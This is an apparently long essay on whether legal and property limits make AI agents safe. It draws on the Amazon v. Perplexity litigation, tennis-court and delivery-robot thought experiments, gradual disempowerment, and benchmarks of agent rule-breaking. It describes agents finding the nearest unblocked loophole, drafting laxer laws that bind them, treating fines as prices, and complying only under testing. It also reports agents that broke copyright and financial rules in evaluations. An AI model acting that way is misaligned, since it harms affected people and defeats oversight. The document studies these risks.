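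Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. It claimed that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without authorisation. In the complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of using legal threats to block innovation.

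On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that the agent entered them with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended her order and set it aside on 4 August.

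The appeal depended on how the software worked. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers with the help of a tool.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges said they were not setting a general rule for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court therefore did not hold that a user's permission overrides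 a website's refusal.

In September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban. Amazon then filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. As of the latest report, dated 1 December, a judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

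An AI can learn little from the appeal ruling about what website owners object to. If Perplexity's own servers had opened Amazon's pages, the same reasoning might have favoured Amazon, even though the effect on its store would have been much the same.

### Why the answers come late

During the appeal, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. The dispute over Hamidi's emails also depended on the choice of analogy. When judges face something new, they usually look for the most similar old case, and several may be about equally similar.

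Courts also have to wait until somebody sues, which usually happens after the harm. The Causbys had lost their business by the time the Supreme Court ruled, 43 years after the first powered flight. Hamidi's case took more than four years. Legislatures can act sooner, as Congress did with the higher airspace, but only if they foresee the problem.

Waiting gives judges more evidence, though with AI the evidence can go out of date quickly. The appeals court called Amazon's argument about cybersecurity risks "weak" because the company had offered little support for it. Bristows' *Agentic AI* points out that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face after the hearing, and raises the question of whether this would have changed the court's analysis.

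### Looking for what no rule blocks

When people cause harm that no law covers, a legal response after the fact is often good enough. Few people search systematically for harmful actions that the law fails to forbid, and most who do are limited by time and embarrassment. A capable AI agent may search much more thoroughly, without intending harm, because it compares many ways to do its task.

Suppose a town has one free public tennis court, with twelve one-hour slots each Saturday. Residents reserve slots on a website, which lets them hold a slot while they make up their minds. There is no limit on how many slots one person can hold, because nobody has ever bothered to hold more than two. A resident asks her AI agent to get her the hour with the best weather. The agent considers four plans:

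| Plan | Value to the client |
|---|---|
| Hold all twelve slots on her account until the forecast is reliable, then release eleven | 10 |
| Do the same through the accounts of relatives who agree to it | 9 |
| Check the website every second and take any good slot that somebody cancels | 7 |
| Reserve one slot now | 5 |

The agent picks the first plan, and other residents find the court full all week. If the town limits each account to one slot, the agent switches to the relatives' accounts, and the court is still full. A limit of one slot per household would stop that, but the agent could then arrange swaps with other people's agents.

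Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Each new rule removes one plan, and the agent moves to the best of those left. That plan is often very similar to the one the town has just banned, because similar plans tend to be attractive for the same reasons. According to Amazon, Perplexity's engineers did something similar by hand when they got past the barrier within a day.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a 2021 prediction by the security researcher Bruce Schneier about an AI that has all the world's financial information and all its laws. Schneier guessed that if its goal were "maximum profit legally", it would find many new loopholes, some too complicated for people ever to notice. This risk is worse than the one at the tennis court, where the residents can at least see that the slots are gone.

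Bajgar and Horenovsky preferred general rights to specific rules for this reason. But a general right to property does not help in the tennis court case, because no resident owns a slot before reserving it.

### Small effects and things nobody owns

One agent holding twelve slots is annoying. If 500 residents have such agents, people without one may never find a free slot, even though each agent contributed little to the shortage and each client wanted only an hour of tennis. Kolt warns that advanced agents, perhaps billions of them, could make rapid small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. He also expects most agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so their decisions could be highly correlated, whereas 500 human players would not all think of the same trick on the same day.

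Kolt acknowledges the counterargument that companies and governments also have abilities no individual has, and that the law has dealt with them for centuries. He thinks the law's record with them is mixed.

Property law is weakest where the accumulated harm falls on something nobody owns. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe coolants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. Nobody owned the ozone layer, and one can of hairspray made no measurable difference to it. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. The property filter described earlier would not have penalized an AI for choosing chlorofluorocarbons when designing spray cans in 1960.

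The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space, including orbits around the Earth, free for all countries to use and forbids any of them to claim part of it as territory. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, and the collision left about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. A company whose satellite is destroyed has lost its own property, but nobody owns the orbit that has become more dangerous for everyone. Regulators partly address this through licences. In 2022 the US communications regulator adopted a rule that satellites in low orbits must come down within five years of finishing their work.

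An AI that learned environmental and space law as well as property law would know the limits those laws set, but it would still have no limit on damaging unowned things that turn out to be fragile before any law protects them.

### Allowed unless forbidden, or forbidden unless approved

Designers have to decide what an AI should do when it finds no rule that covers an action. They can let it do whatever the law does not forbid (default permission) or require it to get approval for anything the law does not clearly permit (default prohibition).

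When no law covers an action, legal systems sometimes permit it and sometimes forbid it. Private people are generally free to do what no law forbids, but a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. English courts also require officials to show legal authority for what they do to people. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers had broken into a writer's house and seized his papers under a minister's warrant. The court found no law that allowed such a warrant, so the messengers were trespassers. Property law combines both approaches, since people need permission to use other people's things but are mostly free elsewhere.

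In the tennis court example, default permission lets the agent hold all twelve slots. The client gets the sunniest hour, her neighbours lose most of a week of planning time, and the town has to notice the problem and rewrite its rules. Under default prohibition, the agent asks the town first. A clerk would probably refuse, but might take several days to answer, and the client could miss her game. She would also have to wait for answers about harmless new plans, such as asking another resident's agent to swap hours.

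The costs of the two defaults can be compared with a simple model, which assumes that the reviewer catches every harmful action and that one answer covers all copies of the agent:

cost of default permission = n · q · H

cost of default prohibition = A + n · r · (1 − q) · B

where:

- n is how many times agents would take the new action before somebody changed the rules;
- q is the probability that the action is harmful;
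- H is the harm each time, if it is harmful;
- A is the cost of asking;
- r is the probability that the reviewer refuses the action although it is harmless;
- B is the benefit each time, if it is harmless.

Suppose that q is 2%, H is 200, A is 5, r is 10% and B is 10. If one agent takes the action once, the loss is 4 under default permission and about 6 under default prohibition, so it is better not to ask. If agents would take the action 500 times, the loss is 2,000 under default permission and only 495 under default prohibition, because copying multiplies the harm while one answer can still apply to every copy. This is a reason to be stricter with AI agents than with people. But if the reviewer refuses half of all harmless actions, the loss under default prohibition rises to 2,455, and default permission is better again.

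The dispute over Comet shows how a cautious default could hinder useful work. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief by civil liberties groups, who warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. A newspaper checking whether a shop charges different customers different prices could not realistically ask the shop for permission first. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that people could accidentally incur serious legal risks if they had to confirm their permission to visit every website. He accepts that site operators need to be able to refuse access to stop attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

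Website owners have started to set their own rules for AI agents before the courts decide. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox*, Walmart and Sephora admit selected shopping agents, while Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. Target has sometimes blocked agents by mistake. An agent that checks each shop's policy can therefore often follow that policy instead of a default rule. It still needs a default for the many sites with no policy, and a block may be accidental.

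Designers could also make the default depend on the action. An agent might try something new once if the effects are easy to undo, but seek approval before the agent or its copies do it hundreds of times. Someone would have to count the actions of all the copies, because no single agent can see the total.

### Analogy and purpose

The most ambitious remedy is to have an AI reason about a new case as a judge would. Kolt and colleagues describe research that builds collections of earlier decisions, which an AI can use as precedents when its rules give no clear answer. They think current systems are not yet ready for this or for Dworkin's approach.

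Considering purpose gives a good answer in the tennis court case. The town lets people hold a slot so that they can check their diaries, and it offers the court free so that many residents can play. An agent that understood these purposes would hold one or two slots, much as a reader of the park rule can see why a memorial truck is different from traffic.

Purpose and analogy worked less well in the Amazon case. Congress wrote the hacking law in 1986 to deal with intruders, and it is hard to say whether a customer's shopping agent is more like an intruder or a better web browser. Experienced judges reached opposite conclusions about the same software. An AI could have found respectable arguments for either result, and an AI with a task to finish has a reason to prefer the result that lets it finish.

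The agent can probably rely on an answer that all the plausible analogies support. If the analogies conflict, as they do for a server that resembles both a lawn and a vase, the agent should treat the matter as unsettled and choose a more familiar plan.

### Asking a human

An agent can also ask for permission, but it has to ask someone with the authority to give it. The client who wants the tennis court cannot consent for the other players. The town can represent them, at least roughly, though the clerk who answers its email may not have that authority.

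Perplexity already knew that Amazon refused permission. The companies disagreed about whether the user's permission was enough without Amazon's, and asking Amazon again could not have settled that. When nobody owns the thing affected, there may be no one to ask. For example, no single office could have approved the use of chlorofluorocarbons on behalf of everyone the ozone layer protects.

Frequent questions also wear people out. Someone who receives 200 requests a day will start approving them unread, and the approval then adds delay but little protection. Questions are most valuable for new actions that are hard to reverse or that many copies of the AI will repeat.

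### A general duty of care

When no specific rule covers an action, courts can also apply a general principle. In the British case *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after finding the remains of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to the people who consume its products. Lord Atkin based this on the principle that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can foresee are likely to injure those closely affected.

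A duty of this kind applies to a new technology from the first day. It could require an AI to consider foreseeable harm before acting, even if no legislator had anticipated the action. It also makes switching to the nearest unblocked strategy less useful to the AI, because a plan similar to a careless one is usually careless too.

The duty also has gaps. Courts apply it mainly to injury and damage to property, and no court would award damages for a lost hour of tennis. It is also hard to enforce against any one of many small contributors to a harm. The usual test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but a capable AI might foresee far more. Kolt mentions proposals for a "reasonable robot" standard, but a court would still have to decide how much foresight to expect from an AI.

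A developer could give an agent a wider duty than the law does by telling it to avoid any foreseeable loss to others, including lost chances to play tennis. But every court reservation takes a slot that somebody else might have wanted, so the agent would have to weigh the players' interests against each other. The wider the duty, the more the agent needs to know about human values, and legal limits were supposed to reduce that need.

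### Agents that help to make the law

Under all these remedies, people write the law and AI systems follow it. Kolt argues that AI agents are also starting to help make it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law about water meters, and the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to use AI in drafting national laws, and some American judges have used AI for research and to help draft opinions.

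An agent with influence over its own rules could loosen them. Kolt describes an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones weakly, so that it or other agents can trade more freely. This would be another unblocked strategy, since the agent removes the obstacle by lawful means. Lobbying and bringing test cases are also legal, so an agent can try to change the law without breaking it, and one that follows the law perfectly might have the strongest reason to try.

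This can happen without any agent scheming. Suppose the town asks an AI to draft new rules for its tennis court, and the AI runs on the same model as most of the residents' agents. If the model doesn't treat holding slots through relatives' accounts as wrong, the draft probably won't forbid it, and the agents will keep doing it. Kolt calls the risk of such shared blind spots a "legal monoculture".

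The law created companies, and they have since used their money and legal rights to shape it, sometimes against the public interest. AI agents could do the same. Some scholars want to give AI agents rights such as the power to make contracts, because they expect trade to make conflict less likely. Kolt worries that this could help agents develop rules hostile to human interests. He also warns that the law could gradually become too complicated for people to understand or take part in making.

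One response is to have AI systems check whether other AI systems obey the law, an idea Kolt traces to O'Keefe's first post on law-following AI, published in 2022. These checkers could catch an agent that breaks a rule, but they would pass one that had lawfully helped to weaken the rule beforehand. Kolt also considers agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, as Hart thought people in a healthy legal system do, and so respect its spirit as well as its wording. He calls building such agents "a tall order", partly because real acceptance is hard to distinguish from good behaviour during tests.

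As a simpler safeguard, a developer could forbid an agent to seek changes in the rules that bind it and require it to disclose any legal drafting it does for a client. This would not cover indirect influence, because every contract an agent signs and every lawsuit it helps to win may shape later practice. A developer could also make an agent ignore any loosening of the law that AI systems helped bring about, until people had independently reviewed the change. The agent would then sometimes follow outdated restrictions.

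## Is an AI that breaks no law harmless?

Claim 4 is that an AI that stays within the law does no unacceptable harm. Testing it requires assessing lawfulness and harm separately. The table shows both for a company that uses robots to deliver parcels in a remote town and an AI agent to buy premises.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | A robot carries a parcel up a customer's path | The agent buys the building that houses the town's only pharmacy, lets the lease run out and stores parcels there |
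| Unlawful | A robot crosses an empty street at 3 a.m. while the signal is red | A robot cuts through a farmer's fence to save time, and his sheep wander onto the road |

Legal limits give the right answer for the parcel and the fence, because in both cases the law forbids an action only if it does harm. They miss the harm in the pharmacy case, where customers now have to travel 40 miles for their medicine, because none of them had a legal right to a pharmacy in that building. With the red signal they make a smaller mistake by being too strict, since they require waiting at 3 a.m. when it helps nobody.

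The pharmacy example is evidence against claim 4, but the red signal example only shows that obeying the law has a downside. Some lawful harm doesn't count against the claim either. A gardener who loses customers to a cheaper rival is worse off, but lawmakers know that competition does this and have chosen to allow it. The claim fails only if the law permits harm that most people would condemn.

### Harm that the law permits

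Some of the clearest examples of lawful harm are cases in which one person lets another die. In 1957 Joseph Yania visited a strip mine that John Bigan operated in Pennsylvania. According to his widow's lawsuit, Bigan urged Yania to jump into a trench holding eight to ten feet of water and did nothing while he drowned. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that Bigan had a moral duty to rescue Yania but no legal one, because Yania was an adult who had chosen to jump.

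Much of the common-law world imposes no general duty to rescue, with exceptions for people such as parents and anyone who caused the danger. A few American states require easy rescues, though Vermont's maximum fine is only $100. Many European countries go further. In Germany, someone who fails to give necessary and reasonable help in an emergency can go to prison for up to a year.

Suppose one of the delivery robots finds a stranger unconscious on the pavement. If it were bound by the same laws as a person, it could legally steer round him and finish its deliveries in most American states, but in Germany it would at least have to call an ambulance.

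Owners may also destroy most of what they own. Louise Johnston of St. Louis instructed her executor in her will to demolish her house. Her neighbours sued, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975) a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition, which would have reduced a $40,000 asset to $650. But Johnston could probably have demolished the house herself while she was alive. The law protects some historic buildings and works of art from their owners, but not most things. In most places, an AI agent told to cut a farm's storage costs could lawfully burn good grain in a year of shortage.

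An owner can also withhold what other people depend on. In the 1890s Edward Pickles dug into his own land and diverted underground water that had been reaching the reservoirs of Bradford, England. The town said he wanted to force it to buy him out. In *Bradford v. Pickles* (1895) the House of Lords held that he was within his rights whatever his motive.

Somebody with enough money can acquire that position. In 2015 Martin Shkreli's company bought the American rights to Daraprim, a drug for a dangerous parasitic infection, and raised the price to $750 a pill, more than 40 times the old price. A federal judge later found that Shkreli had broken competition law by keeping cheaper copies off the market, but the price rise itself was lawful. A law-abiding AI could have charged the same $750 without obstructing competitors, until one of them began selling a cheaper copy.

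O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal, and add that this is often right. A state that punished every selfish act would have to inspect everybody's private life. Kolt and colleagues observe that law covers only a small part of a community's values. The absence of a law against something is weak evidence that people accept it, because lawmakers may have expected something else to hold people back.

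### What else holds people back

The judges in the St. Louis case explained that living owners seldom need a rule against wrecking their own houses because they usually want to enjoy their property or add to it. An AI agent has no such wish unless its goal supplies one.

In their report on a 2025 workshop about law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues list other things that restrain human officials, including fear of prison, damage to their reputation, the unpleasantness of a lawsuit and their own morality. An agent that merely does what its user intends would lack many of these by default. For example, a man who lets a stranger drown faces guilt and his neighbours' disapproval, which a delivery robot would not.

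Limited time and energy restrain people too. Suppose a town has 400 flats for sale. A human investor who can inspect and negotiate for one flat a week buys 52 in a year, and the residents have time to notice and object. An AI agent with enough money could make offers on all 400 in one morning. As Kolt and colleagues point out, lawmakers wrote most laws with human abilities in mind.

The gap need not widen for every AI. Language models learn a lot about morality from what people have written, and developers train them to follow principles that go beyond the law. Customers may also leave a company whose robot leaves people lying in the street. These restraints make an AI safer, but they don't support claim 4, because something other than law prevents the harm.

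### Losing control one lawful step at a time

The largest lawful harm in this debate is that humanity could lose control of its future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a sudden attack or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Most of the steps they describe are lawful today.

They begin with two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both hurt themselves if they neglect people for long.

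If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, this need weakens:

- Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't.
- Investors prefer workers that they can copy to workers who need years of training, and people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over.
- A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
- Companies that profit from the change use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which increases their profits further.

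*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up.

The property filter would stop almost none of this, because a firm is legally allowed to replace its staff, and a landowner who sells to the highest bidder has consented to the sale.

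In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to live. Suppose that a family has an income of $50,000 a year and spends $20,000 on housing, food and energy. If its income grows by 2% a year and those costs grow by 8%, the costs after t years exceed its income when

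20,000 × 1.08ᵗ > 50,000 × 1.02ᵗ

This happens after about 16 years, although nobody has stolen anything from the family.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) disputes several parts of the argument, including whether humans were ever in control. It expects many people to own AI, because developers can already copy a capable model cheaply, and it sees no reason to think that AI systems will collude against humans. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies seldom unite to rob one person, and AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to unite either.

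The point about collusion resembles Katja Grace's view that would-be looters have trouble forming a majority. It is a good reply to scenarios of robbery, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on collusion, because rival bidders can push up the price of land without coordinating.

The point about ownership is stronger. The family would be safe if it owned shares that grew with the AI economy, or if the state taxed AI profits and paid the family an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that such arrangements could keep people prosperous, at least in the milder outcome. But both would depend on a state that no longer needed the family's work or taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues more generally that each safeguard sounds reasonable alone, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but that all of them weaken together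 as the need for people falls.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts a related point about culture. Until now, societies have needed customs that kept people productive, and therefore alive. That need would disappear if AI made human work obsolete.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume technology advances without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their income may not wait 16 years before they strike, riot or elect a government that restricts the machines.

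The argument is a forecast about an economy that does not exist yet, so it is weaker evidence against claim 4 than the drowning in Pennsylvania. If it is correct, however, teaching AI systems to respect property would not prevent the outcome, because property law would protect their owners' purchases as much as anyone else's. Kolt and colleagues hope that laws written for humans could slow AI systems enough for people to monitor them and step in. That works only where a law requires a step that takes human time, such as a public hearing before a sale.

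### Breaches that everyone tolerates

An AI that obeys every law creates a different problem, because people write many laws without expecting full obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who explained that officials like simple rules because they are easy to draft and administer. The people who draft and enforce such rules don't expect to apply them to every case they cover. For example, a rule against crossing on red is simpler than a rule against crossing when it would endanger or delay somebody, but the police usually ignore people who cross on red without doing either.

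Legal scholars have studied what happens when technology removes this slack. The workshop report summarises their work on "perfect enforcement", in which the state detects and punishes every breach. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A recent study of the European Union's data protection law examines what would happen if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced selective enforcement. Rules that regulators rarely enforce could suddenly have serious effects that legislators never intended.

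An AI that always obeys the law produces much the same result without any police. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Necessity may excuse speeding in that case, but it does not excuse the robot at the empty crossing, which would break the law only to save a minute.

Some disobedience may also help improve the law. In 1960 Black students in the American South sat down at lunch counters that served only white customers, and the police arrested many of them for trespass. The owners were using their right to exclude. Four years later Congress took away their right to exclude customers because of race. An AI that strictly protected property rights would have refused to help organise the protests.

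O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a state could trust AI agents to obey the law, it would need fewer investigations and searches, and so would intrude less on the agents' users. They leave open how strictly an agent should obey, since avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking.

If a developer tells robots to treat petty rules as careful local people do, the robots could still cause harm, because some breaches are harmless only when few people commit them. One van that stops in a cycle lane for two minutes inconveniences a few cyclists, but if 300 vans run by copies of the same agent all stop there, the lane becomes unusable.

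### When a fine becomes a price

Another way to allow harmless breaches is to let the AI weigh the penalty against the benefit. The expected fine for crossing an empty street is close to zero, so the robot crosses. But the same calculation gives terrible results for serious offences, because the AI would commit one whenever the benefit exceeded the expected penalty.

In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions. A price is what someone pays to do something the law permits, such as using a parking space. A sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids, such as blocking a fire exit. Both may cost $50, and an agent that looks only at the money cannot tell them apart. O’Keefe's "AI henchman", like the bad man in Holmes's lecture, breaks the law whenever

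G > q · F

where:

- G is the gain from breaking the law instead of obeying it;
- q is the probability of getting caught and punished;
- F is the size of the penalty.

Suppose the delivery company has a drum of used cleaning fluid. A licensed collector charges $1,000 to take it away, and pouring it into a stream takes $100 worth of time, so G is $900. The fluid would do $5,000 of damage to the stream.

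| Fine | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Agent that treats the fine as a price | Agent that treats the law as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3% | $600 | Pollutes | Pays the collector |
| $40,000 | 3% | $1,200 | Pays the collector | Pays the collector |
| $40,000 | 1% | $400 | Pollutes | Pays the collector |

The first agent obeys the law only if the fine exceeds $30,000 at a 3% chance of getting caught, or $90,000 at a 1% chance. A capable agent can also lower that chance, for example by waiting for a night of heavy rain. If copies of the agent at 1,000 branches all face the figures in the first row, they save the company an expected $300,000 and do $5 million of damage.

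Breaking the law sometimes carries no penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state has immunity. An agent that obeyed the law only to avoid penalties would then have no reason to obey it.

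Insurance can further weaken the deterrent effect of liability. Some participants at the workshop doubted that liability alone would make companies careful, because an insured company passes much of the cost to its insurer. In theory, the insurer can counter this by charging careless customers more or helping them improve, but insurance does not seem to have improved protection in cybersecurity, a comparable field.

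People also treat fines as prices. In a 2000 study, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres introduce a fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The economists suggested that parents had begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. The fine was very small, so the study does not show that large penalties fail.

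If the law is a constraint, the agent rules out plans that pollute before it compares the rest, so the size of the fine, the chance of getting caught and the amount of money at stake make no difference. The penalty formula for property rights has nearly the same effect. It applies a numerical penalty to every violation, detected or not, and sets that penalty higher than anything the agent could gain from the task.

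Even with a constraint, the designer must decide how much legal risk the agent may take when it is unsure whether a plan is lawful. The agent also has to recognise when the law does set a price on an act, as a liability rule does. And a strict constraint would again make a robot wait at an empty crossing. A designer could apply the constraint only to serious laws and let the agent follow custom or weigh costs for trivial ones. But somebody would then have to decide which laws are trivial, and a company that pays for a fleet of vans may misjudge how much harm a blocked cycle lane does.

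O'Keefe and colleagues point out that although every society contains some people who obey the law only when it benefits them, people design AI agents and can refuse to deploy any that do the same.

### How far the defences go

Supporters of legal limits can answer that less harm is lawful than it seems, because negligence law already covers much careless damage. Kolt and colleagues make this point about AI accidents in general. It answers the original side-effects problem well, since a robot that knocks over a stranger's vase to save a few seconds has probably been negligent even if no rule mentions vases.

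Courts would still have to decide how careful an AI must be. Under one proposal from the workshop report, an AI would be negligent if it injured people more often than the average for all actors, human and machine, who do the same kind of work. If delivery vehicles average two injuries per million miles, a delivery robot that averages three would fail the test. The test could become stricter as machines improved and lowered the average.

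A test that counts only legal injuries ignores other harms. Negligence law covers the vase but not the stranger on the pavement, who was already unconscious when the robot arrived, or the pharmacy's customers, who had no legal right to the convenience they lost.

A second defence is that the worst outcomes are plainly unlawful. An AI that took over a country by force would have to kill, steal, hack or defraud, which are crimes almost everywhere. If every powerful AI reliably refused to commit them, most of the sudden takeovers that people describe would fail at an early step. This protection is the most valuable thing that legal limits offer, and it requires only the small core of law that nearly all countries share. It is much weaker against governments, which can sometimes make seizure or killing lawful, and it does almost nothing to prevent the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues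 describe.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient, and they do not defend claim 4. Developers would add other aims, such as supporting users' long-term health. This position answers the objection that legal alignment ignores lawful harm by giving up the idea that law alone could solve the side-effects problem. A developer who wants the robot to help the stranger has to teach it something besides the law.

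Kolt and colleagues themselves say that strict compliance with the law can be unjust or harmful, and that AI systems that never resisted the law would create new problems. The term "lower bound" is therefore also misleading, because it suggests that more obedience never makes an AI worse. The lower bound is sound for laws against murder and theft, but not for every law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether developers can establish even this minimum. She agrees that an AI needs moral judgement to follow the law's spirit, and she also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to obey during testing and behaves differently once supervision weakens. Such an agent would pass a test of lawfulness before its release, but that result would give no protection afterwards.

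## Do current AI models keep to the boundaries they can describe?

Hernandez Delgado worries about agents that obey the law only while being tested. In several evaluations from 2025 and 2026, agents often broke rules during the test itself, which is a simpler problem. The models behind these agents had learned a lot of law in training, so ignorance only partly explains the violations.

### Knowing the law

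O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while o3, a later OpenAI model, earned several A+ grades. GPT-5 and o3 are more than a year old, so these results probably understate the newest models' legal knowledge.

High exam scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions in training and the questions may not resemble the problems people bring to lawyers. A student answering an exam question about trespass also knows to look for a legal problem, whereas a robot clearing a garden gets no hint that there might be one.

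Kolt and colleagues point out that most evaluations measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent follows the law while doing other tasks.

### What developers tell their models

According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already requires them to comply with applicable laws. It also ranks rules by priority in a "chain of command".

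Anthropic's original constitution for Claude took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It included the rule about privacy, family and property rights that He and his colleagues reworded in their experiment. The 2026 revision no longer incorporates such texts, but it is meant to give more guidance on what Claude should do when principles conflict.

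Companies also forbid customers from using their models for illegal purposes, and some filters sort harmful requests into legal categories such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. These measures mostly deal with users who ask for something illegal, and are less useful when an agent chooses an unlawful way to carry out an innocent request.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that companies do not generally design current systems to comply with the law. Outsiders also cannot see in any detail how the law influences the design of widely used models.

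### Two hundred photographs

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested how agents handle innocent requests. Each agent had to choose one of 200 photographs for a company's website, a T-shirt or cap, or an investor presentation. Half of the photographs came from the US National Park Service, and anyone may use them. The other half came from a commercial picture library, and the study counted any use of them as infringement.

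The researchers paired photographs that looked about equally good. An agent had to open a file containing the copyright notice to tell which ones it could lawfully use. Eleven models did each task 240 times with each of four wordings of the request, and 176 people without legal training did the same tasks. The table shows how often they chose a restricted photograph. Each range covers the three tasks and, for the models, all models in the group.

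| Wording of the request | People | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry | 33–39% | 40–48% | 48–55% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The human figures are rough because the 176 people were split across twelve combinations of task and wording, with only about 15 in each.

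An agent that picked a photograph blindly would choose a restricted one half the time. Suppose that it always chooses lawfully when it checks the copyright notice and picks blindly when it does not. Then:

violation rate = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the share of runs in which it checks. GPT-5.2 chose a restricted picture for the website in about 40% of runs when nobody mentioned copyright, which would mean that it checked in only a fifth of them. When the request told it to respect copyright, the rate fell to 13%, which would mean that it checked in about three quarters. The real agents were less consistent than this, because some read the notice and used the picture anyway. But the calculation shows how much of the problem could come from not looking.

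The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, every proprietary model was more law-abiding when the user told the agent not to worry about licences than when the user didn't mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may lead these models to treat it as important. People and open-weight models tended to do as the user wished.

The benchmark applies a stricter standard than many offices do. A company that keeps stock photographs in its project folder has often paid for them, so an agent can reasonably assume that it has, though the agent could still ask. When the researchers removed the copyright notices in another version of the test, many models did substantially worse. Most physical property is more like that version, since an object such as a bicycle seldom carries its owner's name.

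### Limits that get in the way of a target

Agents that manage money can do better at their task by breaking a rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated jobs such as managing investments, setting wages and running an online platform. The 828 cases covered deception, discrimination, misuse of private information and numerical limits based on real regulations. The share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for a small Qwen model, and was 10.7% for GPT-5.4.

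Ling and colleagues also varied where the pressure came from. In some cases the user asked the agent to break the rule, in others a manager or client in the simulation pushed for it, and in the rest the agent had only a target to meet. With only a target, the agents still broke rules in 10% to 30% of their actions, depending on the model.

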